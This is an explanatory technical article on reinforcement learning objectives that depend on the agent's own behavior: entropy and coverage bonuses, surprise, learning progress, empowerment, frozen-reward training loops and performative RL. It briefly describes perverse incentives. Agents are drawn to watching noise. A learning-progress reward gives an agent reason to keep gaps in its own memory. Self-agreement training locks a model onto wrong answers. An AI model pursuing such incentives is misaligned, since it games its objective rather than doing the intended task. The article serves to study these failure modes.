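# Objectives that depend on the agent's own behavior distribution and their failure modes

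## What it means for a reward to depend on the agent's own behavior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or controls a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Usually the designer fixes the rule for computing it in advance. For example, the agent might get ten points for picking up a key and nothing for anything else. Under this rule, the key is worth ten points no matter how much time the agent has already spent in the room.

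Some objectives reward an agent for acting unpredictably, visiting many different places, encountering events it failed to predict, learning, or keeping many future options open. These objectives are behavior-dependent because computing the reward requires information about the agent, such as its habits, where it spends its time, or what it has already learned, as well as information about its surroundings. The same action in the same place can earn a large reward one day and none the next because the agent has changed in between. Agents trained this way sometimes do things nobody wanted, such as watching static on a screen, usually because of how the objective is defined.

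### Ordinary reward as a weighted sum

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a position on a game board, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy, written π(a ∣ s), is its rule for choosing: the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) gives the payment. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

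J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

This sum runs over time. One can also add up the same reward by place, and for that one needs the occupancy distribution d, the share of time the agent spends in each state and action when it follows a given policy. With discounting, early steps weigh more:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … ]

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in room A, walks straight to room B and stays there has an occupancy of 0.1 in room A and 0.9 in room B.

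The two ways of counting agree. The expected reward at any one step is the reward of each state and action times its probability at that step. Adding over steps with the discount weights collects those probabilities into d, so that

(1 − γ) J(π) = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a).

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) starts from this well-known identity. If room B gives a reward of 1 and room A gives 0, the agent above scores 0.9. The rewards are fixed weights and the policy affects the score only through d, so the objective is linear in d. Suppose one policy always stays in A, another always stays in B, and the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which to follow. Averaged over runs, it spends half its time in each room, and its score is halfway between the two policies' scores.

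### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Most behavior-dependent objectives use three quantities from information theory. The first is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

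State entropy can't be written as a weighted sum of fixed rewards. A policy that always stays in room A has a state entropy of zero, and so does one that always stays in room B, but the mixture that tosses a coin to choose between them has an entropy of 1 bit. Fixed rewards for A and B can't produce these values, because a linear objective would give the mixture the average of the two policies' values, which is 0. Zahavy and colleagues prove the stronger result that for some objectives of this type, no fixed reward has the same best policies.

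The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal, and its value depends on their order. It is 0.74 bits from a fair coin to a 90/10 coin, but 0.53 bits from the 90/10 coin to the fair coin.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X ∣ Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X ∣ Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone presses one of two buttons at random and a lamp turns red or green. If the color always follows the button, the mutual information between the press and the color is 1 bit. If the color follows the button nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the press remain after seeing the lamp,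 so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the lamp is disconnected from the buttons, the mutual information is zero, no matter how much the color varies.

### Four kinds of objective

Researchers commonly divide rewards into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) describes an extrinsic reward as the output of a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience of the environment. An intrinsic reward does depend on that experience. "Intrinsic" is easy to misread as "internal", but *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan) distinguishes the two. A drive to find food when energy runs low comes from inside the organism, but Oudeyer and Kaplan do not count it as intrinsic because it depends on what the signal means. They do count a drive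 toward surprising situations, whatever those happen to be. A robot rewarded for a full battery therefore has an extrinsic objective, even though the sensor is inside its body.

Surveys classify intrinsic rewards in different ways. Aubret and colleagues sort them by purpose, into surprise, novelty and skill learning. For questions about incentives, it is more useful to sort them by the information needed to compute the reward, which gives four kinds.

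A reward can depend on **the agent's policy at a state**, for example through a bonus of −log π(a ∣ s), which is large for actions the agent rarely takes. If the agent has two buttons and presses one of them nine times in ten, it earns a bonus of 0.15 bits for that button and 3.32 bits for the other. The average is 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of the policy in that state. If the agent starts to press the second button more often, the bonus for that button shrinks. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a widely used algorithm, adds this entropy to the task reward with a weight α called the temperature. As α goes to zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one.

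*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) studies objectives that depend only on the agent's occupancy distribution, which is how often it visits each state. The main example is the entropy of this distribution, which is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. Another is the divergence between this distribution and a target distribution. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) puts imitation in the same family, as a penalty on the squared distance between the agent's occupancy distribution and an expert's.

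Acting randomly is easily confused with visiting states evenly. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, separate the two in the reward r(s, a) − α log π(a ∣ s) − β log d(s), where α weights the randomness of actions and β weights the evenness of state visits. An agent that randomly presses two buttons that do nothing has high action entropy but never leaves the room, while an agent that walks a fixed circuit through ten rooms visits them evenly without any randomness in its actions.

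For a language model, the counterpart of the occupancy distribution is the set of answers it gives to a question. Computing a reward for variety among those answers requires the whole set, and so does computing the opposite reward, which favors an answer that agrees with the majority.

Many agents learn to predict what will happen next, and a reward can depend on these predictions, which change with the agent's history. A reward for surprise equals −log p(s′ ∣ s, a), where p is the agent's own forecast for the next state s′. A reward for information gain is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it. For example, suppose an agent knows that a coin lands on one side 90% of the time but not which side, and considers both equally likely. It tosses the coin once and sees heads. The surprise is 1 bit, since the agent gave heads a chance of one half.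 Its belief that the coin favors heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an information gain of 0.53 bits. After a few hundred tosses, the agent knows the bias and the gain has dropped to almost nothing, but each toss still surprises it by 0.47 bits on average. The tosses have removed the reducible uncertainty about which side the coin favors, and what remains is irreducible uncertainty, or noise.

Learning progress is a third reward of this kind, based on how much prediction error falls over time. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compute it as the expected error of the previous version of the agent's model minus the error of the current version. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) derives both surprise and learning progress as approximations to a quantity the agent cannot compute, the divergence between the environment's true transition probabilities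 and the learned ones. An objective that replaces the intended one because it is easier to compute is a surrogate, and its incentives may differ from those of the original.

Empowerment is the greatest mutual information the agent could create between its next n actions and the state that follows them. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe the calculation as a hypothetical probe that chooses n actions in advance, keeps only the final observation, and finds the distribution over action sequences that makes this observation most informative about them. On an open floor, a robot that can step in four directions or stand still can reach five squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the steps, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment falls to 1.6 bits.

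| What the reward needs | Objective | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at a state | Action entropy | −log π(a ∣ s) |
| Occupancy distribution | State coverage | H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s) |
| Occupancy distribution of each skill z | Diversity of skills | average over z of D(d_z ‖ mean of all d_z) |
| Set of outputs | Self-agreement | 1 if the answer equals the majority answer, otherwise 0 |
| Predictive model | Surprise | −log p(s′ ∣ s, a) |
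| Beliefs about the environment θ, given the history h | Information gain | D( p(θ ∣ h, s, a, s′) ‖ p(θ ∣ h) ) |
| Errors of successive models | Learning progress | expected previous error − current error |
| Effect of actions on later states | Empowerment | max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(a₁…aₙ ; final state) |

The boundaries between these kinds of reward are not sharp. One popular bonus gives the agent 1/√N for entering a state it has now visited N times. This bonus serves the same purpose as a reward for even coverage, but the agent computes it from a record of its past, and Aubret and colleagues classify it under surprise. Empowerment is an unusual case because it does not always depend on the learner. If the environment's rules are known and do not change, exact empowerment is a fixed property of each state, regardless of the agent's habits. It depends on the learner once the agent has to estimate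 it from its own beliefs about what its actions do, as in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018).

### The learner's memory as part of the state

When a reward depends on visit counts or a predictive model, the same state can give different rewards at different times. Under the 1/√N bonus, a room gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent that sees only the room cannot tell which reward to expect. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) compares this to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. The best policy would have to alternate, which a policy that sees the state but not the time step cannot do.

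Their remedy is to show the agent the counts. The room and the table of counts together form a larger state. The reward is a fixed function of that larger state, and the counts follow a fixed rule that adds one for the state just entered, so the result is an ordinary Markov decision process. Creus Castanyer and colleagues applied the same step to other bonuses, including one based on a running estimate of the state distribution, and their agents explored better in tasks ranging from mazes to 3D navigation. The only formal condition is that each memory update depends only on the current memory and the latest transition. In principle, a predictive model also qualifies if its parameters and any stored training data count as part of the state, but that is far more than one could feed to a policy in practice.

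In an ordinary decision process, a good policy steers toward states that lead to more reward. If the state includes the agent's memory, the memory also becomes an outcome, and the policy has the same reason to steer it. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no more reward once its predictions are perfect, so a memory with gaps allows more future reward than a complete one. The definition of the reward creates this incentive, though whether the agent can act on it depends on what its actions can affect and how far ahead it plans.

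This conversion does not cover every case. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two rooms, then stays in the one it chose. Its occupancy entropy across runs is 1 bit, but its memory of any single run records only one room. The exact entropy of d depends on all the runs the policy could produce, so the record of a single run is not enough to determine it.

### Why designers use these objectives

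The most common reason is that task rewards can be sparse. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard test, the agent has to cross rooms and find objects such as keys, and it gets no reward until it finds an object or reaches an exit. Random button presses almost never get that far, so, as Aubret and colleagues point out, the agent finds no reward and has nothing to learn from. A designer could add rewards for intermediate steps by hand, but that takes expert knowledge and often introduces errors. A bonus for novelty or surprise rewards the agent along the way without anyone having to know the route. The same problem arises when a language model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, and *Count Counts* (2025) adds a count-based bonus to the training of such models.

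Robustness is the main argument for action entropy in particular. A policy that keeps several good actions in use loses less if one of them turns out worse than expected. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) formalizes this by showing that maximizing reward plus action entropy is equivalent to a problem in which the agent must do well under the worst reward function in some set.

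Sometimes there is no task reward. Hazan and colleagues start with an agent in an unfamiliar environment without a reward signal and ask what it could usefully learn there. Similarly, when there is no answer key, a language model can be trained on agreement with its own answers, using the majority answer in place of the key.

In the first two cases, the behavior-dependent part is normally a bonus added to a task reward, r = r_task + β r_intrinsic, and the weight β matters because small bonuses add up. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at every step is worth 2 in total, twice as much as a single immediate task reward of 1, so an agent that must choose between them will take the bonus. The 1/√N bonus limits this problem because it shrinks with repetition, but a bonus for surprise doesn't shrink when the surprise comes from pure noise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement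 Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can pull the trained policy away from the best solution of the task, and describes the usual precaution of decaying the weight over time. Decaying the weight doesn't help when the behavior-dependent objective is the only one, because there is no task reward left to optimize.

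## Why no fixed reward can stand in for these objectives

Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some objectives, no fixed reward has the same best policies. A designer therefore can't always write down a table of rewards and run a standard learning algorithm on it. Researchers instead recompute the reward as the agent's behavior changes, but this method can cycle or settle on a bad policy unless the objective has the right shape.

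### Every fixed reward has a deterministic best policy

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with one door on the left and one on the right. It goes through one of them, and the run ends in that room. Its policy is a single number p, the probability of going left. The objective is the entropy of where it ends up:

F(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Natural logarithms suit derivatives better than base 2, and they put the maximum, at p = ½, at 0.693.

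No fixed reward makes p = ½ the only optimal policy. With a reward of a for the left room and b for the right, the expected reward is pa + (1 − p)b, which is linear in p. If a is larger, the only optimal policy is to always go left, and if b is larger, it is to always go right. If a and b are equal, every policy gets the same expected reward, so p = ½ is optimal, but so is always going left, which has zero entropy.

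The argument also holds for decision processes with many steps. In any state, the value of a random choice is the average of the actions' values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the value of the best action. Replacing the random choice with the best action in every state therefore gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good. This means every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy. The entropy objective in the hallway has none, so no fixed reward can have the same set of optimal policies, as Zahavy and colleagues' lemma states.

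The usual way of computing good policies fails for a related reason. The Bellman equation gives the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so an algorithm can work backward from the end. This works only if a visit to a state is worth the same whatever the agent does elsewhere. Under an entropy objective, a visit to a room is worth less the more often the agent gets there by other routes. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses different algorithms, including one with near-optimal guarantees that needs no prior knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

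Searching directly over policies has its own difficulty, because entropy is concave in the occupancy distribution but not in the policy. A function is concave if its value at a mixture is always at least the average of its values at the parts. Hazan and colleagues show that concavity in the policy fails with a six-state example. Suppose an agent makes two left-or-right choices. Two lefts lead to room A, two rights lead to room C, and one of each leads to room B. One policy goes left first with probability ⅔. After a first left it picks its second direction by a fair coin toss, and after a first right it always goes right again. This policy reaches each room a third of the time, and so does its mirror image. Averaging the two policies choice by choice gives a policy that starts left half the time and repeats its first choice three times in four. It reaches rooms A, B and C with probabilities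 ⅜, ¼ and ⅜. This distribution has lower entropy than the even split that each original policy achieves.

The remedy is to treat the occupancy distribution d(s, a) as the unknown. The achievable occupancy distributions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also achievable. When a concave function is maximized over this set, every local maximum is also a global maximum, even though the same problem looks irregular when written in terms of the policy. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) recovers the policy in the standard way, dividing d(s, a) by the total occupancy of s to get the probability of action a.

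### Freezing the reward

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm estimates how often the current policy visits each state, computes a reward from those frequencies, holds that reward fixed, and finds a policy that does well on it. It then adds the new policy to a mixture of all the earlier ones and starts again. Finding the new policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can handle that step.

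The reward is the derivative of the objective with respect to d(s), which measures how much the objective would rise if the agent spent slightly more time in s. For entropy, this is −ln d(s) − 1. The −1 is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which policy is best and can be dropped.

Suppose the agent in the hallway starts at p = 0.9. The frozen reward is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for the left room and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 for the right. The best response is to go right every time, which scores 2.303 but lowers the policy's entropy from 0.325 to zero. The agent now never visits the left room, so the next frozen reward for that room is infinite, or 4.6 if a small constant of 0.01 is added inside the logarithm. From then on, the best response alternates between always going left and always going right, so every policy after the first has zero entropy.

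If the reward depends on the average of all policies so far, the swings die down:

| Round | Average p | Reward for left | Reward for right | Best response | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 2.303 | always right | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.799 | 0.598 | always left | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.457 | 1.003 | always right | 0.657 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.744 | 0.644 | always left | 0.692 |
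| 4 | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.868 | always right | 0.680 |
| 5 | 0.483 | 0.727 | 0.660 | always left | 0.693 |

The average approaches ½, although each new policy is still always left or always right.

Averaging works because a concave function lies below its tangent lines. The frozen reward is the slope of such a tangent, so it can only overestimate the gain from changing the policy. The gain that the best response makes on the frozen reward is therefore at least as large as the whole remaining gap to the optimum. Giving the new policy a weight of η in the mixture secures a fraction η of that gain, minus an error from the curvature of the objective. If β bounds the curvature, then

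new gap ≤ (1 − η) × old gap + βη².

With a full jump (η = 1), the error term can cancel the whole gain. With small steps, the gap shrinks until it is about βη. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture gets within ε of the optimum after about (10β/ε) ln(10B/ε) rounds, where B bounds the size of the frozen reward. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy doesn't meet the conditions, because its slope is infinite at states the agent never visits. Their version for entropy adds a small constant inside the logarithm, and the number of rounds then grows with the number of states.

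A mixture of this kind picks one of its policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state, weighted by how often each policy visits that state, gives a single policy with the same occupancy distribution as the mixture.

Another way to avoid the swings is to move the policy only part of the way toward the best response. Online mirror descent does this by adding α times the current action values to a running total and choosing actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of that total. In the hallway, this multiplies the log-odds ln[p/(1 − p)] by 1 − α at every step. With α = 0.5, p goes from 0.9 to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.57 without averaging. With α = 2, it alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, and with α above 2 the swings grow. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, Pérolat and colleagues, 2021)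 reports experiments in which mirror descent converged much faster than averaging best responses.

### A game between policies and rewards

Zahavy and colleagues describe the same loop as a game between two players. For the entropy objective, the game rests on this identity:

H(d) = min over r of [ Σ r(s) d(s) + ln Σ e^(−r(s)) ]

The policy player chooses d to maximize the quantity in brackets, and the cost player chooses the rewards r to minimize it. While r is fixed, the second term is a constant, so the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The cost player's best reply to d is r(s) = −ln d(s), which is the frozen reward. Other concave objectives have identities of the same form with a different second term.

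In the hallway, the game is much like guessing which hand holds a coin. A player who always responds to the opponent's last move keeps switching sides, but the share of time spent on each side settles at one half. At equilibrium, both rooms give the policy player the same reward, 0.693. Knowing these final rewards would not be enough to work out the right policy, because every policy is optimal under them.

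A player's average regret is how much better it would have done per round with the best single choice in hindsight. By the convergence theorem, if the two players' average regrets are at most ε and δ, the average occupancy distribution is within ε + δ of the optimum. Standard algorithms shrink both regrets at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

This guarantee applies only to the average, not to the last policy. Lin and colleagues also prove their 2026 result for a mixture that picks uniformly among all the policies from training, so a developer who keeps only the final policy can't rely on it. Zahavy and colleagues also suggest feeding the changing rewards to deep reinforcement learning agents, but only as a heuristic. When the objective is not concave, their loop still runs but gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable score.

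### Rewarding certainty

Reversing the sign rewards the agent for predictable behavior. The objective becomes p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is convex, and the frozen reward is ln d(s). At p = 0.9, this reward is −0.105 for the left room and −2.303 for the right, so the best response is to choose the left room every time. Once the agent does so, the reward is 0 for the left room and minus infinity for the right, and the agent never leaves. If it had started at p = 0.1, it would have ended up always choosing the right room for the same reason.

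A third policy, p = ½, is also optimal for its own frozen reward, because both rooms then give a reward of −0.693 and every policy scores the same. Yet it is the worst policy for this objective. Any small imbalance pushes the agent away from it, but an exactly balanced agent gets no signal to move.

Always going left and always going right are equally good here, so locking onto either does no harm. Suppose the right room also holds a task reward of 0.5. Always going right then scores 0.5, the best possible, and always going left scores 0. If the agent starts at p = 0.9, the frozen reward is −0.105 for left and −2.303 + 0.5 = −1.803 for right, so the agent still locks onto the left room, and further training never gets it out. Training a language model to agree with its own majority answer has the same structure.

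The difference between the two signs is general. Let g be the derivative of the objective F at an occupancy distribution d, and suppose d is optimal for its own frozen reward, so that no achievable d′ gets a higher total under g. If F is concave, then for every d′

F(d′) ≤ F(d) + Σ g(s, a) [d′(s, a) − d(s, a)] ≤ F(d).

The first inequality holds because a concave function lies below its tangent, and the second because d is optimal for g. So d is the global optimum. Geist and colleagues prove this and the converse, that every global optimum is optimal for its own frozen reward.

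For a convex objective, the first inequality is reversed, so a best response never lowers the score and the training loop does not oscillate. The loop stops at the first policy that is optimal for its own frozen reward, even if that policy scores badly on the objective. For a concave objective, switching fully to the best response can overshoot, but any policy that is optimal for its own frozen reward also maximizes the objective. Both statements assume that the agent can adopt any policy. If a neural network can represent only some policies, the achievable distributions may no longer form a convex set, and the guarantee for concave objectives can fail.

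### The reward as written and the true derivative

The argument above needs the frozen reward to be the derivative of the objective. Designers often use something simpler. Many objectives have the form

F(d) = Σ d(s) f(d(s)),

which is the average of f(d(s)) over the states the agent visits. The obvious reward for visiting s is then f(d(s)), the reward as written. By the product rule, the derivative with respect to d(s) is f(d(s)) + d(s) f′(d(s)). The reward as written leaves out the second term, which accounts for the fact that more visits to s change the payment for all visits to s.

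For entropy, f(d) = −ln d, so d·f′(d) = −1 in every state. Because the occupancy shares sum to one, adding this constant to the reward changes every policy's score by the same amount, so freezing the reward as written is harmless.

For a power function f(d) = dᵏ, the missing term is k·dᵏ, so the derivative is (1 + k) times the reward as written. If k is greater than −1, this only changes the scale. For example, a bonus of 1/√d is twice the derivative of Σ √d(s), and the same policies are optimal for both. The scale matters when there is also a task reward. An agent that freezes r_task + β/√d ends up at the optimum of an objective that weights the coverage term by 2β instead of β.

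For k below −1, the factor 1 + k is negative and the two rewards point in opposite directions. For example, if f(d) = 1/d², then F is the sum of 1/d(s) over the two rooms. At p = 0.9, F is 11.1. The reward as written is 1.2 for the left room and 100 for the right, so the agent moves toward visiting the two rooms equally often. At p = ½, F has fallen to 4, its lowest possible value, so the agent has minimized the objective it was meant to maximize.

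The missing term is harmless only in the rare cases where it amounts to a constant shift and a positive change of scale, which requires d·f′ = (c − 1)f + b for some constants b and c with c > 0. The only solutions are logarithms and powers dᵏ with k > −1, each with an optional constant added. The smoothed entropy that Hazan and colleagues use does not quite meet this condition. With f(d) = −ln(d + σ), the missing term is −d/(d + σ), which is close to −1 for states the agent visits often and zero for states it never visits. The reward as written therefore undervalues new states by up to one nat relative to familiar ones.

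### A crowd of identical agents

Geist and colleagues explain frozen rewards with a mean-field game, a model of a crowd so large that no single member affects it. Everyone follows the same policy, and the reward in each place depends on how the crowd is distributed. Each member treats the reward as fixed because its own choices don't change that distribution. The policy is a Nash equilibrium if no member gains by deviating alone, which is the same as the policy being optimal for the frozen reward it produces.

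With 90% of the crowd in the left room, members earn 0.325 on average, and a member who switches to always choosing the right room earns 2.303. The difference of 1.98 is the policy's exploitability, the most that a single member can gain by deviating. At p = ½ it is zero. Exploitability is a useful measure of progress because it is always zero at an equilibrium, while the maximum of F is usually unknown. However, measuring it takes a lot of computation because each measurement requires finding a best response.

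Geist and colleagues prove that F is concave exactly when the game is monotone, which roughly means that the members dislike crowding. In the certainty example, members prefer to be where everyone else is, like drivers choosing a side of the road, and such games can have several equilibria. The comparison also shows that Hazan and colleagues' loop is fictitious play, a classic procedure in which each player responds to the average of past play. Using known results on optimization, Geist and colleagues derive the first convergence rate for step-by-step fictitious play in such games. If the reward changes smoothly with the crowd, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.

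### Stable and optimal policies

Unlike a member of a crowd, a real agent changes its own reward through its policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies this in a broader setting, where the agent's policy can alter both the rewards and the way the environment responds. A recommender system, for example, changes who uses it and how they behave. The paper defines two kinds of solution. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it brings about, and performatively optimal if it scores highest once its effect on the environment is counted.

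Stable and optimal policies can differ even with one state and two actions. Let θ be the probability of action a, and let ε be a small positive number. Action a gives a reward of ½ − εθ, and action b gives ½ + εθ. If the agent always chooses b, then θ = 0 and both actions give ½, so the policy is stable because the agent has no reason to change. But the average reward is highest at θ = ¼, where it reaches ½ + ε/8, because choosing a more often raises the reward for b. This policy is optimal but not stable, since b now gives more than a and an agent that treated the rewards as fixed would switch to always choosing b.

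The average reward in this example is ½ + εθ − 2εθ², which is concave in θ, but the stable policy is still not optimal. Treating the rewards as fixed omits the product-rule term for how they change with the policy. At θ = 0, the actions have equal rewards, but the derivative of the average reward with respect to θ is ε. For entropy, the omitted term is a constant, so the stable and optimal policies coincide.

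Repeated retraining aims for a stable policy by freezing the environment, finding the best policy, and repeating. Mandal and colleagues prove that it converges if the objective includes a penalty of (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)² with a large enough λ. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed dynamics and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, their formula requires λ to be above roughly 76,000, so the penalty would far outweigh rewards between 0 and 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller λ.

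*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method for reaching a performatively optimal policy. The algorithm tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and estimates the slope of the score from the differences. In the two-action example, it might compare θ = 0.1, which averages ½ + 0.08ε, with θ = 0.2, which averages ½ + 0.12ε, and raise θ, whereas retraining on frozen rewards would lower it.

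Their guarantee requires the objective to include a bonus for random actions, with a weight large enough to dominate the environment's response to the policy. Any policy where the slope is zero is then globally optimal. With a smaller weight, such a policy is only close to optimal, and the gap grows with the environment's sensitivity. Because the objective includes the bonus, its optimal policy may differ from the best policy for the reward alone.

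### One run against many

A high entropy of d does not mean that any single run covers much. Even at the optimum, p = ½, the agent in the hallway visits only one of the two rooms in each run.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. A policy that sees only the current position can do no better than choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. If it chooses each room with equal probability, coverage is even on average, but half of the runs explore the same room twice and never enter the other. A deterministic policy that remembers which room it has visited can go to the other one next, so it covers both rooms in every run.

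Memory doesn't help when the objective depends only on the average over runs. A policy that sees only the current state can match the occupancy distribution of any policy that uses its history, by choosing each action in each state as often as the history-based policy does on average. Memory matters only when the entropy is computed for each run separately and then averaged. Mutti and colleagues prove that, in this case, some deterministic policy with memory is optimal. They also prove that if the best memoryless policy has to randomize in some state, it does strictly worse from that point on than a policy with memory.

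For a concave objective, the average of the single-run scores can't exceed the score of the average run. For a linear objective, the two are equal, so ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore the distinction. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) bound the loss from optimizing the many-run objective when only n runs will count, and the bound shrinks like 1/√n. It is loosest at n = 1, the case of a robot that learns in simulation and then gets a single attempt in the real world. They also tested three very small problems: exploration, cautious investment and imitation. The policy optimized for a single run explored evenly and matched the expert exactly in every run, while the policy optimized for many runs sometimes failed at both and did worse on the investment task.

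Longer runs don't necessarily remove the difference. Mutti and colleagues suggested that it disappears when runs are infinitely long, but Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that it persists with discounting. In their counterexample, which resembles the hallway, the agent chooses one of two states and stays there forever. Suppose the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, the discount factor is close to one, and the objective penalizes the sum of squared occupancy shares. The many-run penalty is then 0.5, while the expected penalty over K runs is 0.5 + 1/(2K), which is 1 for a single run and 0.55 for ten.

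A single-run objective can be written as a fixed reward, but only by using many more states. If the state is the entire history, the reward can be F of the agent's visit record at the end of the run and zero before then. The result is an ordinary decision process with a deterministic optimal policy. Lemma 1 doesn't apply, because it concerns rewards for states and actions in the original, smaller process. With ten states and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible histories. Keeping only the visit counts reduces this to about ten million possible tables of counts, but that number also grows very quickly with the size of the environment. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist.

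### The mother who tosses a coin

This preference for a coin toss is also familiar to economists. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty*, Mark Machina (1989) describes a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either one.

Her preference violates the independence axiom, one of the premises of the theory that rational agents maximize expected utility. According to the axiom, someone who is indifferent between X and Y stays indifferent when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. If that third option is Y itself and the mix is half and half, X becomes a coin toss between X and Y, while Y stays the same. The toss must therefore be as good as Y. State entropy violates the axiom in the same way, since always going left and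 always going right both score 0, while a coin toss between them scores 0.693. People have long doubted the axiom, and the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate.

A standard objection is that people with such preferences can't carry out their own plans. Suppose the coin favors the daughter. The mother can still either give her the treat or toss again. She prefers a toss to giving it away outright, so she keeps tossing and never gives the treat to anyone. Machina replies that she remembers having tossed. The son has had his chance, and giving the treat to the daughter after a fair toss is different from giving it to her without one. The objection works only if the mother must judge her remaining options as though the toss had never happened.

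The hallway agent has the same problem if it can reconsider at the door. If its policy depends only on its position, it tosses again because it has no record of the first toss. With memory, it can act on the first result, as the mother can, but the run still covers only one room. Mutti and colleagues' explorer instead uses memory to visit the second room after the first, so it doesn't need a coin. Its objective is an ordinary expected value over complete runs and therefore satisfies the independence axiom. A toss between a run that covers only the left room and one that covers only the right is worth no more than either.

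The mother's preference can also satisfy the axiom if "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" counts as a separate outcome from "the daughter gets the treat". That requires a record of the toss, but a log of visited rooms contains only the result.

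## Rewarding random choice of actions

Soft actor-critic is an example of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximizes the task reward plus its policy's entropy in each state, with the temperature α as the weight:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· ∣ sₜ)) ) ]

In some tasks, an agent that maximizes this sum gives up most of the task reward to act more randomly. Language models, by contrast, tend to lose their randomness during reinforcement learning, and a bonus meant to preserve it can turn their output into gibberish.

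### Soft values and the exponential policy

Action entropy avoids a difficulty that state entropy has. How randomly the agent acts in a room doesn't depend on how often it goes there, so a visit has a definite value and the Bellman equation still works. The values simply include the entropy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s, a)] + α H(π(· ∣ s))

V is the soft value of a state and Q the soft value of an action. To find the best policy in a state, suppose the agent moves a little probability from one action to another. At the optimum this changes nothing, so Q(s, a) − α ln π(a ∣ s) must be the same for every action. It follows that

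π(a ∣ s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

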